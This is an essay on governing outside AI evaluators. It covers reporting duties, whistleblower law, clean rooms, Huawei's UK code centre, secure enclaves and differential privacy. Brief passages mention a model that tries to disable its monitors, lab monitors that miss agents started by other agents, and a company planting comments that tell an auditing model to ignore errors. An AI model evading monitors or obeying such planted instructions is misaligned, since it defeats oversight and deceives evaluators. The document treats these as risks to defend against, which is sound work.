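No comparable law specifies whom an AI evaluator must inform or by when. Section 10A also protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they say in their reports to the SEC, whereas an evaluator who wrongly accused a company of fraud could be sued for defamation or breach of contract.

The auditor also has a stronger bargaining position. A public company must have an auditor and must disclose within four business days if the auditor resigns or is dismissed, which investors notice. An AI company that falls out with an evaluator can usually let the agreement expire without telling anyone.

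A law copied from Section 10A would also miss much of what matters, because it would cover only illegal acts. It may be legal, for example, for a company to internally use a model that tries to disable its monitors. A version for AI would need to list dangers as well as crimes, such as a company concealing from its board a serious loss of control over a model. The list should be short, because evaluators disagree about what is dangerous much more than accountants disagree about what is double counting.

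Evaluators could put most of the procedure into their contracts now. Transluce can already take disputes about access and redactions to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so that committee would be a natural recipient for the report in step 3. The contract could give the committee a fixed number of days to respond, then let the evaluator disclose the finding to one named authority. An evaluator would rarely be competent to carry out step 1 for a revenue entry, so the contract should let it report a suspicion without first deciding whether anyone broke the law.

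### Protection for the person who reports

An evaluator with no duty to report a finding may still choose to report it. Whether the law protects the evaluator depends on where it works and what it has found.

| Law | What it protects | Are outside evaluators covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Confidential disclosure of a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | Yes, as individuals |
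| California's SB 53 | Reports of catastrophic danger or violations of the Act, made to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing specific to whistleblowers | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Reports of breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Probably, if the work falls under a member state's law |

The trade-secret immunity in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) is the most useful of the American laws. It protects any "individual", so a METR researcher could use it, though METR as an organisation might not be able to. It also covers trade secrets that a person puts in a court filing under seal. But it does not cover talking to a journalist, publishing a report, or warning an official about a danger that breaks no law. It removes liability only under trade-secret law, so a company could still try to sue for breach of a confidentiality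 clause. Judges are often reluctant to enforce such a clause against someone who reported a crime, but few people would want to test this at their own expense.

SEC Rule 21F-17 fills much of this gap for the revenue entry. It forbids impeding anyone, employee or not, from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't protect outside evaluators who do much the same work. It also doesn't protect employees for talking to those evaluators, because it only covers reports made to certain people, and outside evaluators aren't among them. This gap is worrying given the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing three researchers in October.

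The RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, relies on New York's general labour law to protect whistleblowers. That law covers some independent contractors who work for a company as individuals. It would probably not help an employee of METR or Apollo Research against OpenAI, because OpenAI is not their employer.

The European directive is much broader. It covers contractors' and suppliers' staff, the self-employed and volunteers, provided they learned about the breach through their work. It forbids the retaliation that evaluators have most reason to fear, such as cancelling a contract or blacklisting, and also protects the organisation a whistleblower works for. Since August 2, 2026, it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It does not override legal privilege, so the lawyer's memo in the earlier example would stay secret. The directive may also not protect an American evaluator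 working in San Francisco.

### Would companies stop letting evaluators in?

The main argument against a duty to report is that companies give evaluators access voluntarily and could stop. They could also remove anything awkward before evaluators arrive, or choose evaluators known for not looking very hard. Employees might say less to evaluators who were legally required to report it. Evaluators who had to report everything they became aware of would also have a reason to avoid finding out. If the duty led companies to refuse access altogether, outsiders would lose a chance to learn about dangers much larger than the crimes it was meant to expose.

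These fears are reasonable, but similar predictions have been wrong before. The judge in the Diversified Industries case feared that companies would stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate them, and they did not. A legal duty also helps the evaluator, because a company can hardly accuse it of betrayal for doing what the law requires of every evaluator. If the duty came only from a contract, each company could look for an evaluator that did not insist on it.

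The risk that companies will withdraw access also varies a lot with the kind of discovery. Reporting an abuse image does almost no harm to an honest company, since it has to report the image anyway. Reporting a threat to somebody's life reveals no trade secrets. Legislators could now require evaluators to report both, and companies would have trouble explaining in public why they objected.

Corporate crime is harder to handle, because the people who decide whether to give an evaluator access may be the ones it would have to report. While access is voluntary, it is better to give evaluators a clear right to report such crimes than a duty. The duty in Section 10A works because public companies cannot avoid audits. Large AI developers will be in a similar position from 2028, when Illinois will start requiring compliance audits, and the legislature could add a reporting duty for those auditors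 before the first audit begins.

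## Clean rooms and Huawei's UK code centre: controlling who reads and what they do next

Most of the secrets an evaluator picks up at an AI company involve neither crimes nor dangers, so nobody needs to report them. But competitors would want them, and the evaluator may be working for one next month. Computer makers solved a similar problem in the 1980s by having one group read a rival's code and a different group write the competing version. A British centre that inspects equipment from the Chinese company Huawei took another approach. It let a small group read the code but controlled who they were, where they worked and whom they told.

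### Copying the IBM PC

IBM's personal computer, launched in 1981, had start-up software called the BIOS, which also let other programs use the keyboard, screen and disks. To sell a computer that ran the same programs, a company needed a BIOS that behaved the same way. IBM had printed its BIOS code in a manual but owned the copyright, and companies that copied the code ended up in court.

Copyright forbids copying, but it does not stop someone from writing similar code independently. Phoenix Technologies, then a Boston software company, took advantage of this in 1983 and 1984, as History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios* recounts. It used a clean room, a procedure that separates people who have seen protected information from people who could exploit it. A typical clean room works like this:

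1. One team reads the original code and writes a specification of what it does, such as what a program must send to read from a disk and what it gets back.
2. A reviewer, often a lawyer, removes anything that shows how the original code does it.
3. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the specification.
4. The second team sends its questions through the reviewer, and the company keeps every message so that it can show a court what the team knew.

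A former Phoenix worker recalled on the classiccmp mailing list (2004) that the company looked for programmers who had never seen IBM's manual or even written code for that type of processor. It found some who had worked with a Texas Instruments chip, and he had heard that their code looked odd. That would have helped Phoenix in court, since odd-looking code is unlikely to be a copy.

Compaq, which also cloned the IBM PC, was just as strict. In Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Canion says the company's lawyers warned that anyone who had even glanced at IBM's code could taint the project. One advantage of such a strict rule is that it is much easier to establish whether someone has opened a manual than how much they remember of it.

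Clean rooms protect AI secrets less well than they protect copyrighted code. Phoenix's specification could describe what IBM's code did, because copyright protected only the way IBM had written it. But trade-secret law also protects ideas. If a lab discovers that a certain kind of training data makes its agents far more reliable, the secret fits in one sentence, and any specification containing that sentence reveals it. A reviewer who handles AI secrets therefore has to remove much more from the specification.

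### A clean room as evidence

In the 1980s the Japanese company NEC sold processors that could replace Intel's 8086 and 8088. Intel accused NEC of copying the Intel chips' microcode, the built-in instructions that carry out each of a processor's commands. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), NEC argued that microcode was part of the hardware and that Intel had forfeited its copyright, and, as a fallback, that it had not copied the microcode.

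NEC's designer had studied Intel's microcode, so the company could not claim to have designed its chips in a clean room. Instead, at the trial, it presented microcode that had been written in one. An engineer who had seen neither company's microcode received the hardware and wrote his own version. According to Tech Monitor, NEC said the result was very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences.

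In *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp* (1989), US District Judge William Gray ruled that microcode could be copyrighted, but left open whether the limited number of ways to write it excused the similarities between NEC's code and Intel's. He then found that NEC had not infringed. According to the trade site Smarter MSP, the court called the clean-room microcode "persuasive evidence" for NEC. If someone who has never seen Intel's code writes similar code, the hardware probably leaves programmers little choice. NEC would have won even without this evidence, because Intel had lost its copyright by letting licensees sell chips without a copyright notice, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*.

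Evaluators could use the same kind of experiment to defend themselves. Suppose METR reads one lab's training records and later proposes a test to a second lab, and the first lab complains that the test reveals its secret. METR could give the same assignment and the published research to a few specialists who have worked with neither lab. If most of them propose the same test, the complaint is weak, because information that outsiders can readily work out is generally not a trade secret. If none of them do, METR would need to explain where it got the idea.

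### Reading a rival's prices

Competing companies that plan to merge use a version of the clean room. Until the deal closes, competition law forbids them to coordinate their prices, but the buyer needs to know what the other company's contracts are worth. The two companies therefore appoint a clean team, usually outside consultants and lawyers, and sometimes employees who have nothing to do with sales. The team reads the price each customer pays but gives the buyer's managers only aggregates, such as regional averages, after a lawyer has checked them. If the deal collapses, any employees on the team usually have to stay out of pricing and sales jobs for several months.

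Aggregates can also reveal individual figures. Suppose the team reports that ten contracts have an average price of $100, and later that nine of them have an average of $98. The buyer can subtract the nine-contract total of $882 from the ten-contract total of $1,000 and work out that the tenth customer pays $118.

This problem is worst when there are only two companies. If an evaluator reports that two labs' monitors caught an average of 70% of planted attacks, a lab that knows it caught 90% also knows that its rival caught 50%. With four labs, as in METR's report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, three would have to share their scores to work out the fourth's exactly. An evaluator with two clients should avoid reporting averages.

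### When the reader changes jobs

Readers still remember what they saw, and American courts disagree about what should happen when one of them goes to work for a competitor.

William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its pricing and distribution plans for the coming year. In 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which made Gatorade and was buying Snapple, both rivals to PepsiCo's drinks. He had promised PepsiCo confidentiality but had never agreed not to join a competitor. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for about five months. It reasoned that he could not help relying on PepsiCo's plans when he made decisions for Quaker, an argument that lawyers call inevitable disclosure. His lack of candour with PepsiCo about the move also influenced the court.

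California rejects this argument. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeals court refused to bar a sales executive from working for a competing lock maker merely because of what he knew. It pointed out that inevitable disclosure would in effect bind him to a non-compete agreement he had never signed, and California generally refuses to enforce even signed ones. His old employer could still sue if he used its secrets or threatened to. Since 2016, federal trade-secret law has likewise allowed judges to put conditions on a new job if there is evidence of threatened misuse, but not merely because of what the person knows.

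OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are all based in the San Francisco Bay Area, so California's rule matters most. A clause barring a METR researcher from taking a job at Anthropic after studying OpenAI might well be void there. Cooling-off terms, like those in OpenAI's protocols for its assessors, would be safer if they restricted assignments rather than jobs. METR could promise that nobody who has read OpenAI's training records will evaluate Anthropic for six months, and keep paying those people to do other work.

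The labs' worries about evaluators are also a little inconsistent. A researcher can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days, knowing far more about OpenAI's methods than an evaluator who spent six weeks there. Labs tolerate this because they have no choice and because they benefit from it when hiring. The best argument for being stricter with evaluators is that they can work for several labs in the same year, and each lab needs to trust them.

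### Huawei's code centre in Banbury

British operators bought a lot of Huawei equipment for their phone and broadband networks, and officials worried that the Chinese state might use it to spy on or disrupt those networks. In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement between the company and the government. Its staff, 39 people at the end of 2019, examined Huawei's source code and hardware for weaknesses.

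Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BT's Chinese Kit* (2013) reports that Parliament's intelligence committee saw a risk of "Huawei effectively policing themselves". The committee wanted GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, to take over. The government's national security adviser, Kim Darroch, reviewed the arrangement and disagreed. According to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), his reason was that Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, so outsiders would have had trouble getting full access to its code and engineers.

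The government controlled almost everything else. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they got it, typically for six months. After Darroch's review, GCHQ led the appointment of senior managers. Its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), decided which products the centre examined. An oversight board, set up in 2014 and later chaired by the head of the NCSC, had a Huawei executive as deputy chair, and GCHQ could settle any disagreement. Every year, the government paid security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young to check whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered.

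Huawei paid for its own evaluation but had limited influence over it, because somebody else chose the managers, the products and the auditors. This is a good argument that it can sometimes be acceptable for a company to pay its evaluator. By contrast, an AI company that pays for an evaluation often also negotiates the scope and approves the staff.

Huawei's ownership still caused problems for the centre. US restrictions on exports to Huawei UK in 2019 also covered the centre and delayed some of its testing tools. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, Huawei and the NCSC had to move the centre into a new company in November 2020 to keep it running. A contractual problem that year also limited the NCSC's choice of products in practice, which the Oversight Board said must not happen.

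The centre did its core work only inside its own secure building, which protected the code. During the pandemic, fewer people could be in the building at once, so product evaluations fell from 42 in 2019 to 24 in 2020. Staff spent some of the remaining time developing tools. An AI evaluator that can read transcripts only in one locked room should have similar work ready for when the room is unavailable.

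### What the centre found

The first difficulty was confirming that the code in Banbury was the code in the phone networks. The centre tried to do this by building the software from Huawei's source code and comparing the result with what Huawei had shipped. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), the first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code. Huawei appears to have supplied the full code since 2017, and by the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight product builds. For most of its first decade, the centre could not be sure that it was inspecting the software the networks used. AI evaluators face the same risk if a company gives them a slightly different model from the one it uses.

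The centre found many basic mistakes, including default passwords, weak encryption and memory errors that an attacker could reach from outside. Huawei was using an old operating system whose maker was about to end its main support, and four British operators had five versions of the same 5G base station between them. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them on time, but the fix added a command that switched off other protections.

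The NCSC did not think the Chinese state had caused any of these defects. The centre had opened because of fears about spying, but its most useful finding was that Huawei wrote bad software. The board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks. In 2020 Huawei repaired the particular flaws well, but the board saw no overall improvement in quality.

### Who learned of a flaw first

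From 2012 the centre reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected phone operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time, so operators could protect their networks before Huawei had written a fix. Telling the operators is the most unusual part, because AI evaluators normally tell only the company that made the product, and its customers hear later or not at all.

The one exception was a flaw serious enough to matter to the whole country. The centre could then delay sending Huawei the full details while British organisations protected themselves, as it did in 2019. That same year, the auditors found that three reports had reached Huawei before they reached the NCSC or the operators. All three concerned minor flaws, and the centre changed its software so that nobody could create Huawei's report before the others. An AI evaluator could easily copy this safeguard.

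The board published a report every year, and all its members, including Huawei's representatives, had to keep what they learned confidential. The members unanimously agreed the harsh reports for 2019 and 2020, and neither had a secret annex. The reports described kinds of defects in some detail without giving attackers instructions, so they are a good model for AI evaluators who want to publish security findings.

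Publication then stopped, and City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a *Telegraph* report that Nadine Dorries, then the minister responsible, made the decision. The board's rules let the national security adviser decide how to distribute its reports, so neither the board nor the centre had a right to publish on its own. Evaluators' contracts usually guard against a company suppressing a report, but a government may also want to suppress one.

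### When the tester could use the flaw

GCHQ protects British networks but also breaks into foreign ones. By 2013 Huawei's equipment was in use in 140 countries, so a flaw found in Banbury could have helped GCHQ spy abroad until someone fixed it. UNSCOM had a similar conflict of interest in Iraq, where American intelligence had its own uses for what the inspectors collected.

In 2018 GCHQ's NCSC announced, "we do not disclose every vulnerability we find". GCHQ decides which ones to keep secret through its Equities Process. The test is whether keeping a flaw secret has a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to *The Equities Process* by IPCO, the office that oversees Britain's intelligence agencies. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that officials review each decision within twelve months. The NCSC also discloses important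 flaws to software makers, including a major one to Microsoft that Lawfare describes.

IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* shows that the head of the NCSC, who also chaired the Huawei centre's oversight board, chaired the committee supervising the Equities Process, so the same official could be on both sides of the decision. There is no public sign that GCHQ exploited a flaw found at Banbury. The practice of telling everybody at once made this difficult, because once Huawei knew about a flaw, GCHQ could not count on it staying unpatched. The delay in 2019 temporarily removed that protection. It may have been right for Britain, but it left Huawei's customers in other countries exposed for longer.

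Telling the manufacturer immediately also carries a risk. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, so a second state that could exploit a flaw may learn of it soon after Huawei does.

### Government testers of AI

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has concentrated on national security since 2025. The British institute belongs to the science ministry and the American one to the Commerce Department. Neither breaks into foreign networks, so their conflict of interest is weaker than GCHQ's, but both work with agencies that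 do. The American centre has led a task force on AI and national security that includes the National Security Agency.

How much the conflict matters depends on what the testers find. A trick that makes a model help with hacking is probably of little use to a spy agency, which could get a less restricted model by asking for one. A security flaw that lets an intruder read foreign users' chats would be far more useful, as would flaws that a model discovers in other companies' software during a hacking test. A government tester could end up with a collection of unknown flaws in browsers and phones without looking for them.

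Government rules only partly cover the flaws that evaluators find. The British process applies to flaws known to GCHQ, so it may not cover one that the institute finds and never passes on. The American process, which the White House published in 2017, covers flaws that the government discovers, and the National Security Agency runs its secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. Hurel and her co-authors list state-sponsored attackers among the dangers of giving outsiders access to models, but their study leaves out government regulators.

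AI companies should ask government testers to follow the rule used in Banbury. The tester would report a flaw to the AI company and to the maker of any other affected software at the same time as it told any other part of government. An official with no intelligence role could approve a short delay with a fixed end date. If a government refused these terms, the company would at least know the conditions under which it was giving access.

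### One evaluator, two rival labs

Suppose an evaluator called Heron is to test how well two rival labs, Larch and Maple, monitor their AI agents. It could work as follows:

1. **Separate the people.** One team reads only Larch's material and another only Maple's. A third group designs the tests and reads neither. A reviewer whom both labs accept handles everything that passes between them.
2. **Record what Heron already knows.** Before anyone opens a file, Heron gives a neutral holder a dated list of the tests and suspicions it already has. If Larch later complains about a test on the list, Heron can prove that it didn't come from Larch.
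3. **Read on site.** Each team works on the lab's premises and machines, and a copy of its notes goes to the neutral holder.
4. **Pass on tests, not explanations.** The Larch team discovers that Larch's monitor ignores agents started by other agents, because of an unusual way in which Larch trains them. It proposes a test of whether monitors cover such agents. The reviewer removes the training method, checks that a specialist could have thought of the test from published work, and sends it to the designers. They add it to a batch of twenty new tests for both labs, so Maple can't tell which one came from Larch.
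5. **Settle doubtful cases.** If the test itself would reveal a secret, the reviewer asks Larch for permission. If Larch refuses and the danger is serious, an arbitrator chooses wording that warns Maple while revealing as little as possible.
6. **Report flaws immediately.** Larch hears about the hole in its monitor the same day. If the cause is in software that both labs use, Heron tells the software's maker and both labs together, without saying where it found the problem.
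7. **Publish without averages.** Heron reports whether each lab met a standard that it published beforehand. The contracts set a publication date that neither lab nor any government sponsor can postpone, except for a short delay to fix a dangerous flaw.
8. **Control assignments afterwards.** Members of the Larch team wait six months before working on Maple, or longer if Larch has not yet released the model they studied. They remain free to change employers, but must still keep Larch's secrets.

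If Larch later accuses Heron of giving Maple a secret, Heron can show what each person read and what the reviewer let through. It can also repeat NEC's experiment, using specialists who have seen neither lab's material.

The reviewer is the weak point because nobody else hears from both teams. It would help to show the reviewer only short written proposals, not the files behind them, and to choose someone with no plans to work in AI research. An evaluator too small to split into three groups would do better to finish at Larch, wait, and then start at Maple.

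## Secure enclaves: letting a program read what no person sees

Even if an evaluator like Heron carefully separates its teams, someone still reads each lab's secrets and remembers them. A program could do some of that reading instead. If it runs in a secure enclave, which even the machine's operator can't see into, it can give the evaluator the agreed kind of answer and then delete everything else.

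### How an enclave audit works

Whoever operates a computer can normally read anything on it and can run one program while claiming to run another. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave prevents both. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.

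The hardware shows which program is running by producing an attestation, a signed report that identifies the software by its hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. Ideally the code is public, so anyone can rebuild the program and check that its hash matches the one in the report. Each user sends the enclave a random number to include in the report, so the operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one.

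Suppose a company wants to keep its model's weights secret, and an evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret so that the company can't train the model on them. They could proceed as follows:

1. They agree on the code that will run. Each can give the other a fake model or fake questions to practise with.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a cloud provider's computer. This gives that side only one extra power, which is to switch the enclave off.
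3. Each side asks for an attestation and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. If they differ, it sends nothing.
4. The company sends in its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted questions.
5. Once both sides have approved the run, the program tests the model and releases only the agreed result, to one side or both.
6. The enclave shuts down and deletes the rest.

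When the code itself contains secrets, the company can black out parts of it. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only basic operations from an agreed list, such as adding numbers, none of which can send data out.

The two sides no longer have to trust each other, but they must trust the chip's maker and assume it will not collude with the cloud provider. A mistake in the agreed code could also expose secrets.

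### Trials with real models

The first trial between two organisations took place in 2024 and involved OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, and staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a very small test. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 chip.

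Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which Anthropic would not have accepted for one of its own models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not protect any real secrets.

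In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the cost by testing Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in an Amazon enclave that could not use a graphics chip. They had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests.

| | Enclave | Ordinary graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, in tokens (word-pieces) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
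| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The enclave setup cost about 48 times as much per token, mostly because it didn't use a graphics chip. The enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost. The lower accuracy was partly due to the compression.

Their design also publishes each result in a public log, along with the fingerprints of the model and the test. When a customer uses the model in another enclave, that enclave can prove that it is running the model the auditors tested. Huawei's code centre had no such proof for most of its first decade.

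Enclaves now slow programs down much less than they once did. In 2026 the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight graphics chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), who work for Tinfoil, the enclave's supplier, report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the model took about 7% longer than it would have outside an enclave, or about a third longer with tools that record its internal signals. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, the hardware is ready for real use, but somebody still has to build and test the software that would let evaluators study a model's internals safely.

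In August 2026 Google announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, the nonprofit institute where Miles Brundage works, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts no model had seen, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a similar test with its own prompts.

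Trask and colleagues give no scores, so the trial provides no evidence about whether the model is safe. They also report weaknesses in the trial. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting the proprietary parts would have taken too much work. Google also owned the cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI accepted this arrangement, which required more trust in Google than the theory does.

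AVERI's staff also read the model's answers themselves. This was harmless because answers to test prompts don't contain customers' chats or companies' accounts. Evaluators are far more likely to learn something by accident from logs and internal documents, so a program would have to read those instead.

### A language model as the auditor

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) puts a language model in the enclave and lets it search the company's files. The evaluator sends it questions, and it can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Ordinary code checks every reply, so even an evaluator who tricked the model into quoting a file would not receive the quotation.

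He tried this on the published code of 21 computer science papers, asking among other things whether the code did what the paper described. Each full audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. When he gave the system the wrong paper as a test, it correctly answered no every time. It was less consistent on vaguer questions, such as whether the code looked complete. Between the two runs, 18 of its 63 answers to these questions changed, although the code was the same. An evaluator should therefore ask precise questions and should not accuse anybody on the basis of a one-word answer.

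Rowstron only simulated the enclave, and Gemini 3 Pro, the model that read the files, ran on Google's servers. A lab would not accept that for its training records, so the model would have to run inside the enclave. Pour Demain's trial suggests this is practical.

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes a related 2026 design, known as an auditor in a box, that has a working version on real enclave hardware. Both sides sign a plan that lists what an open-source language model may look for. The program never evaluates a question outside the plan, and changing the plan requires new signatures from both. The design is mainly meant to let an AI company monitor a business customer whose data it has promised not to keep. The customer can verify that the company is looking for, say, bioweapons and not for the political opinions of the customer's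 employees.

METR could use the same design to keep checking something after a visit ends. For example, a program could check every week whether any training run had rewarded a model's written reasoning, and send METR a yes or a no. With such a program, Anthropic might have discovered its mistake much sooner. METR would still have to return occasionally to check that the program was connected to the real training records.

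A company could try to cheat by hiding instructions in its files, such as a comment telling the auditing model to ignore errors. Because the model is open-source, the company could practise on its own copy first. Rowstron's system cannot prevent this, but it fingerprints every file before the questions begin, so a company that cheats leaves permanent evidence.

A company could also leave out embarrassing files. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that the company keep its records but give the verifier signed fingerprints of them. The verifier can later pick records at random for the company to put into a secure environment, and any record the company has altered will no longer match its fingerprint. This does not help if the company never recorded an event.

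### How much twenty answers can reveal

If a program answers only yes or no, both sides can calculate the most the evaluator could learn. Twenty answers have 2^20 possible combinations, or about a million, so they reveal at most 20 bits, even if the evaluator chooses each question based on earlier answers. Rowstron allows four possible replies, so each answer reveals at most two bits, and his limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits per session.

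A frontier model's weights amount to trillions of bits, so nobody could steal them this way, but many secrets amount to only a few bits. In the earlier example, a file in a transcript gave the proportion of synthetic text in a training run. An evaluator could ask whether the proportion was above 50%, then above 25% or 75% depending on the answer, and find it to the nearest percentage point in seven questions. A single question is enough to learn whether a lab uses a particular training technique. The company therefore needs to read the questions as well as count them.

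The limit should also apply to the total across all sessions. An 80-bit limit per session keeps a single session from revealing a whole 256-bit encryption key, but four sessions would allow 320 bits, which is enough for the whole key. How long the program takes to answer can also reveal information. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, though he did not build this. Forty questions would then take more than 13 hours, which is slow but tolerable for an audit.

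### Counting chats without exposing a user

Even a count can reveal what was in one person's chat. If the exact number of chats with dangerous medical advice is 340 with someone's chat included and 339 without it, anyone who learns both numbers knows that this chat contained such advice. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to the count. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists differential privacy alongside enclaves as a safeguard for outside evaluations.

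A number called epsilon measures the strength of the protection, and a smaller epsilon means stronger protection. Adding or removing one person's chat can change the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^epsilon, where e is about 2.718. The usual way to protect a count is to add Laplace noise, a random number that is equally likely to be positive or negative and is usually close to zero. One chat can change a count by at most 1, so the scale of the noise is 1 divided by epsilon. With an epsilon of 0.5, the scale is 2, and the published count will be off by 2 on average and within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time. Errors of this size make little difference to an evaluator when the true count is 340.

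With an epsilon of 0.5, seeing the count can change the odds someone gives to a suspicion about a user by a factor of at most 1.65. If an employer thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee's chat is among those counted, seeing the count can raise that to at most 62%.

Each additional count about the same chats weakens the privacy guarantee. Under basic composition, the simplest rule, the epsilons add up, so ten counts with an epsilon of 0.5 each have a total epsilon of 5.

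| Counts released | Total epsilon | A 50% suspicion can rise to | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 60% |

These are worst cases, and a real snoop would usually learn much less, but an epsilon of 5 is still a weak guarantee. To keep the total at 0.5, the program would have to give each of the ten counts an epsilon of 0.05, which raises the noise scale to 20. That much noise is fine for a count in the thousands but makes a count of 30 useless. If the ten counts cover separate groups of chats, however, each chat affects only one count, so the total stays at 0.5 even when each count has an epsilon of 0.5.

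The guarantee described so far covers only a single chat. A user with 30 matching chats could change the count by 30, so the epsilon for that user would be 15 instead of 0.5. To prevent this, the program should count each matching user once instead of counting chats. The users whose de-identified chats went to the newspapers' lawyers got no comparable guarantee.

Noise protects individual users, but the company cannot use it to hide that hundreds of them got dangerous advice. Noise also makes rare events, such as a single user planning a shooting, impossible to detect. With a noise scale of 2, the program will report a count of 3 or more about one time in nine even when the true count is zero.

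### What nobody thought to ask

A fixed program finds only what someone programmed it to look for. For example, nobody could have known beforehand to include a question about the environment variable that misled Anthropic's monitoring. Charnock and colleagues warn that overly restrictive terms could stop evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings, and a signed list of permitted questions is about as restrictive as terms can be.

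A language model could answer a broader question, such as whether anything alarming happened. But the evaluator needs to know what happened, so a bare "yes" is nearly useless, and a useful description may contain the secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors AI-written summaries of material that is too sensitive to share. That is reasonable, but a 2,000-character summary can carry up to about 16,000 bits, so the limit on leakage offers very little protection. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a second model from a different vendor supervises the one that handles the private documents. This should catch obvious leaks such as names, but both models may miss a trade secret that reads like an ordinary sentence.

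Sometimes the answer that the lab and the evaluator agreed the enclave could release is itself sensitive, such as whether the lab rewards its model's written reasoning. An enclave can protect the records behind that answer, but the two parties still have to agree in the contract whether the evaluator may publish it.

For most evaluations, the best use of an enclave is therefore to narrow what people read. Suppose a program reads 500 transcripts and selects 20 for the evaluator, who also reads 20 of the others at random to see what the program missed. The evaluator still reads enough to notice surprises, but never opens the other 460.

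### If someone can open the machine

In 2025 researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that defeat enclaves when the attacker has physical access to the computer. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail works against Intel's and AMD's latest enclaves and breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

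The makers replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* does offer updates for a different flaw that requires physical access, even though that flaw falls outside what the company promises to prevent. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" enclaves are supposed to address.

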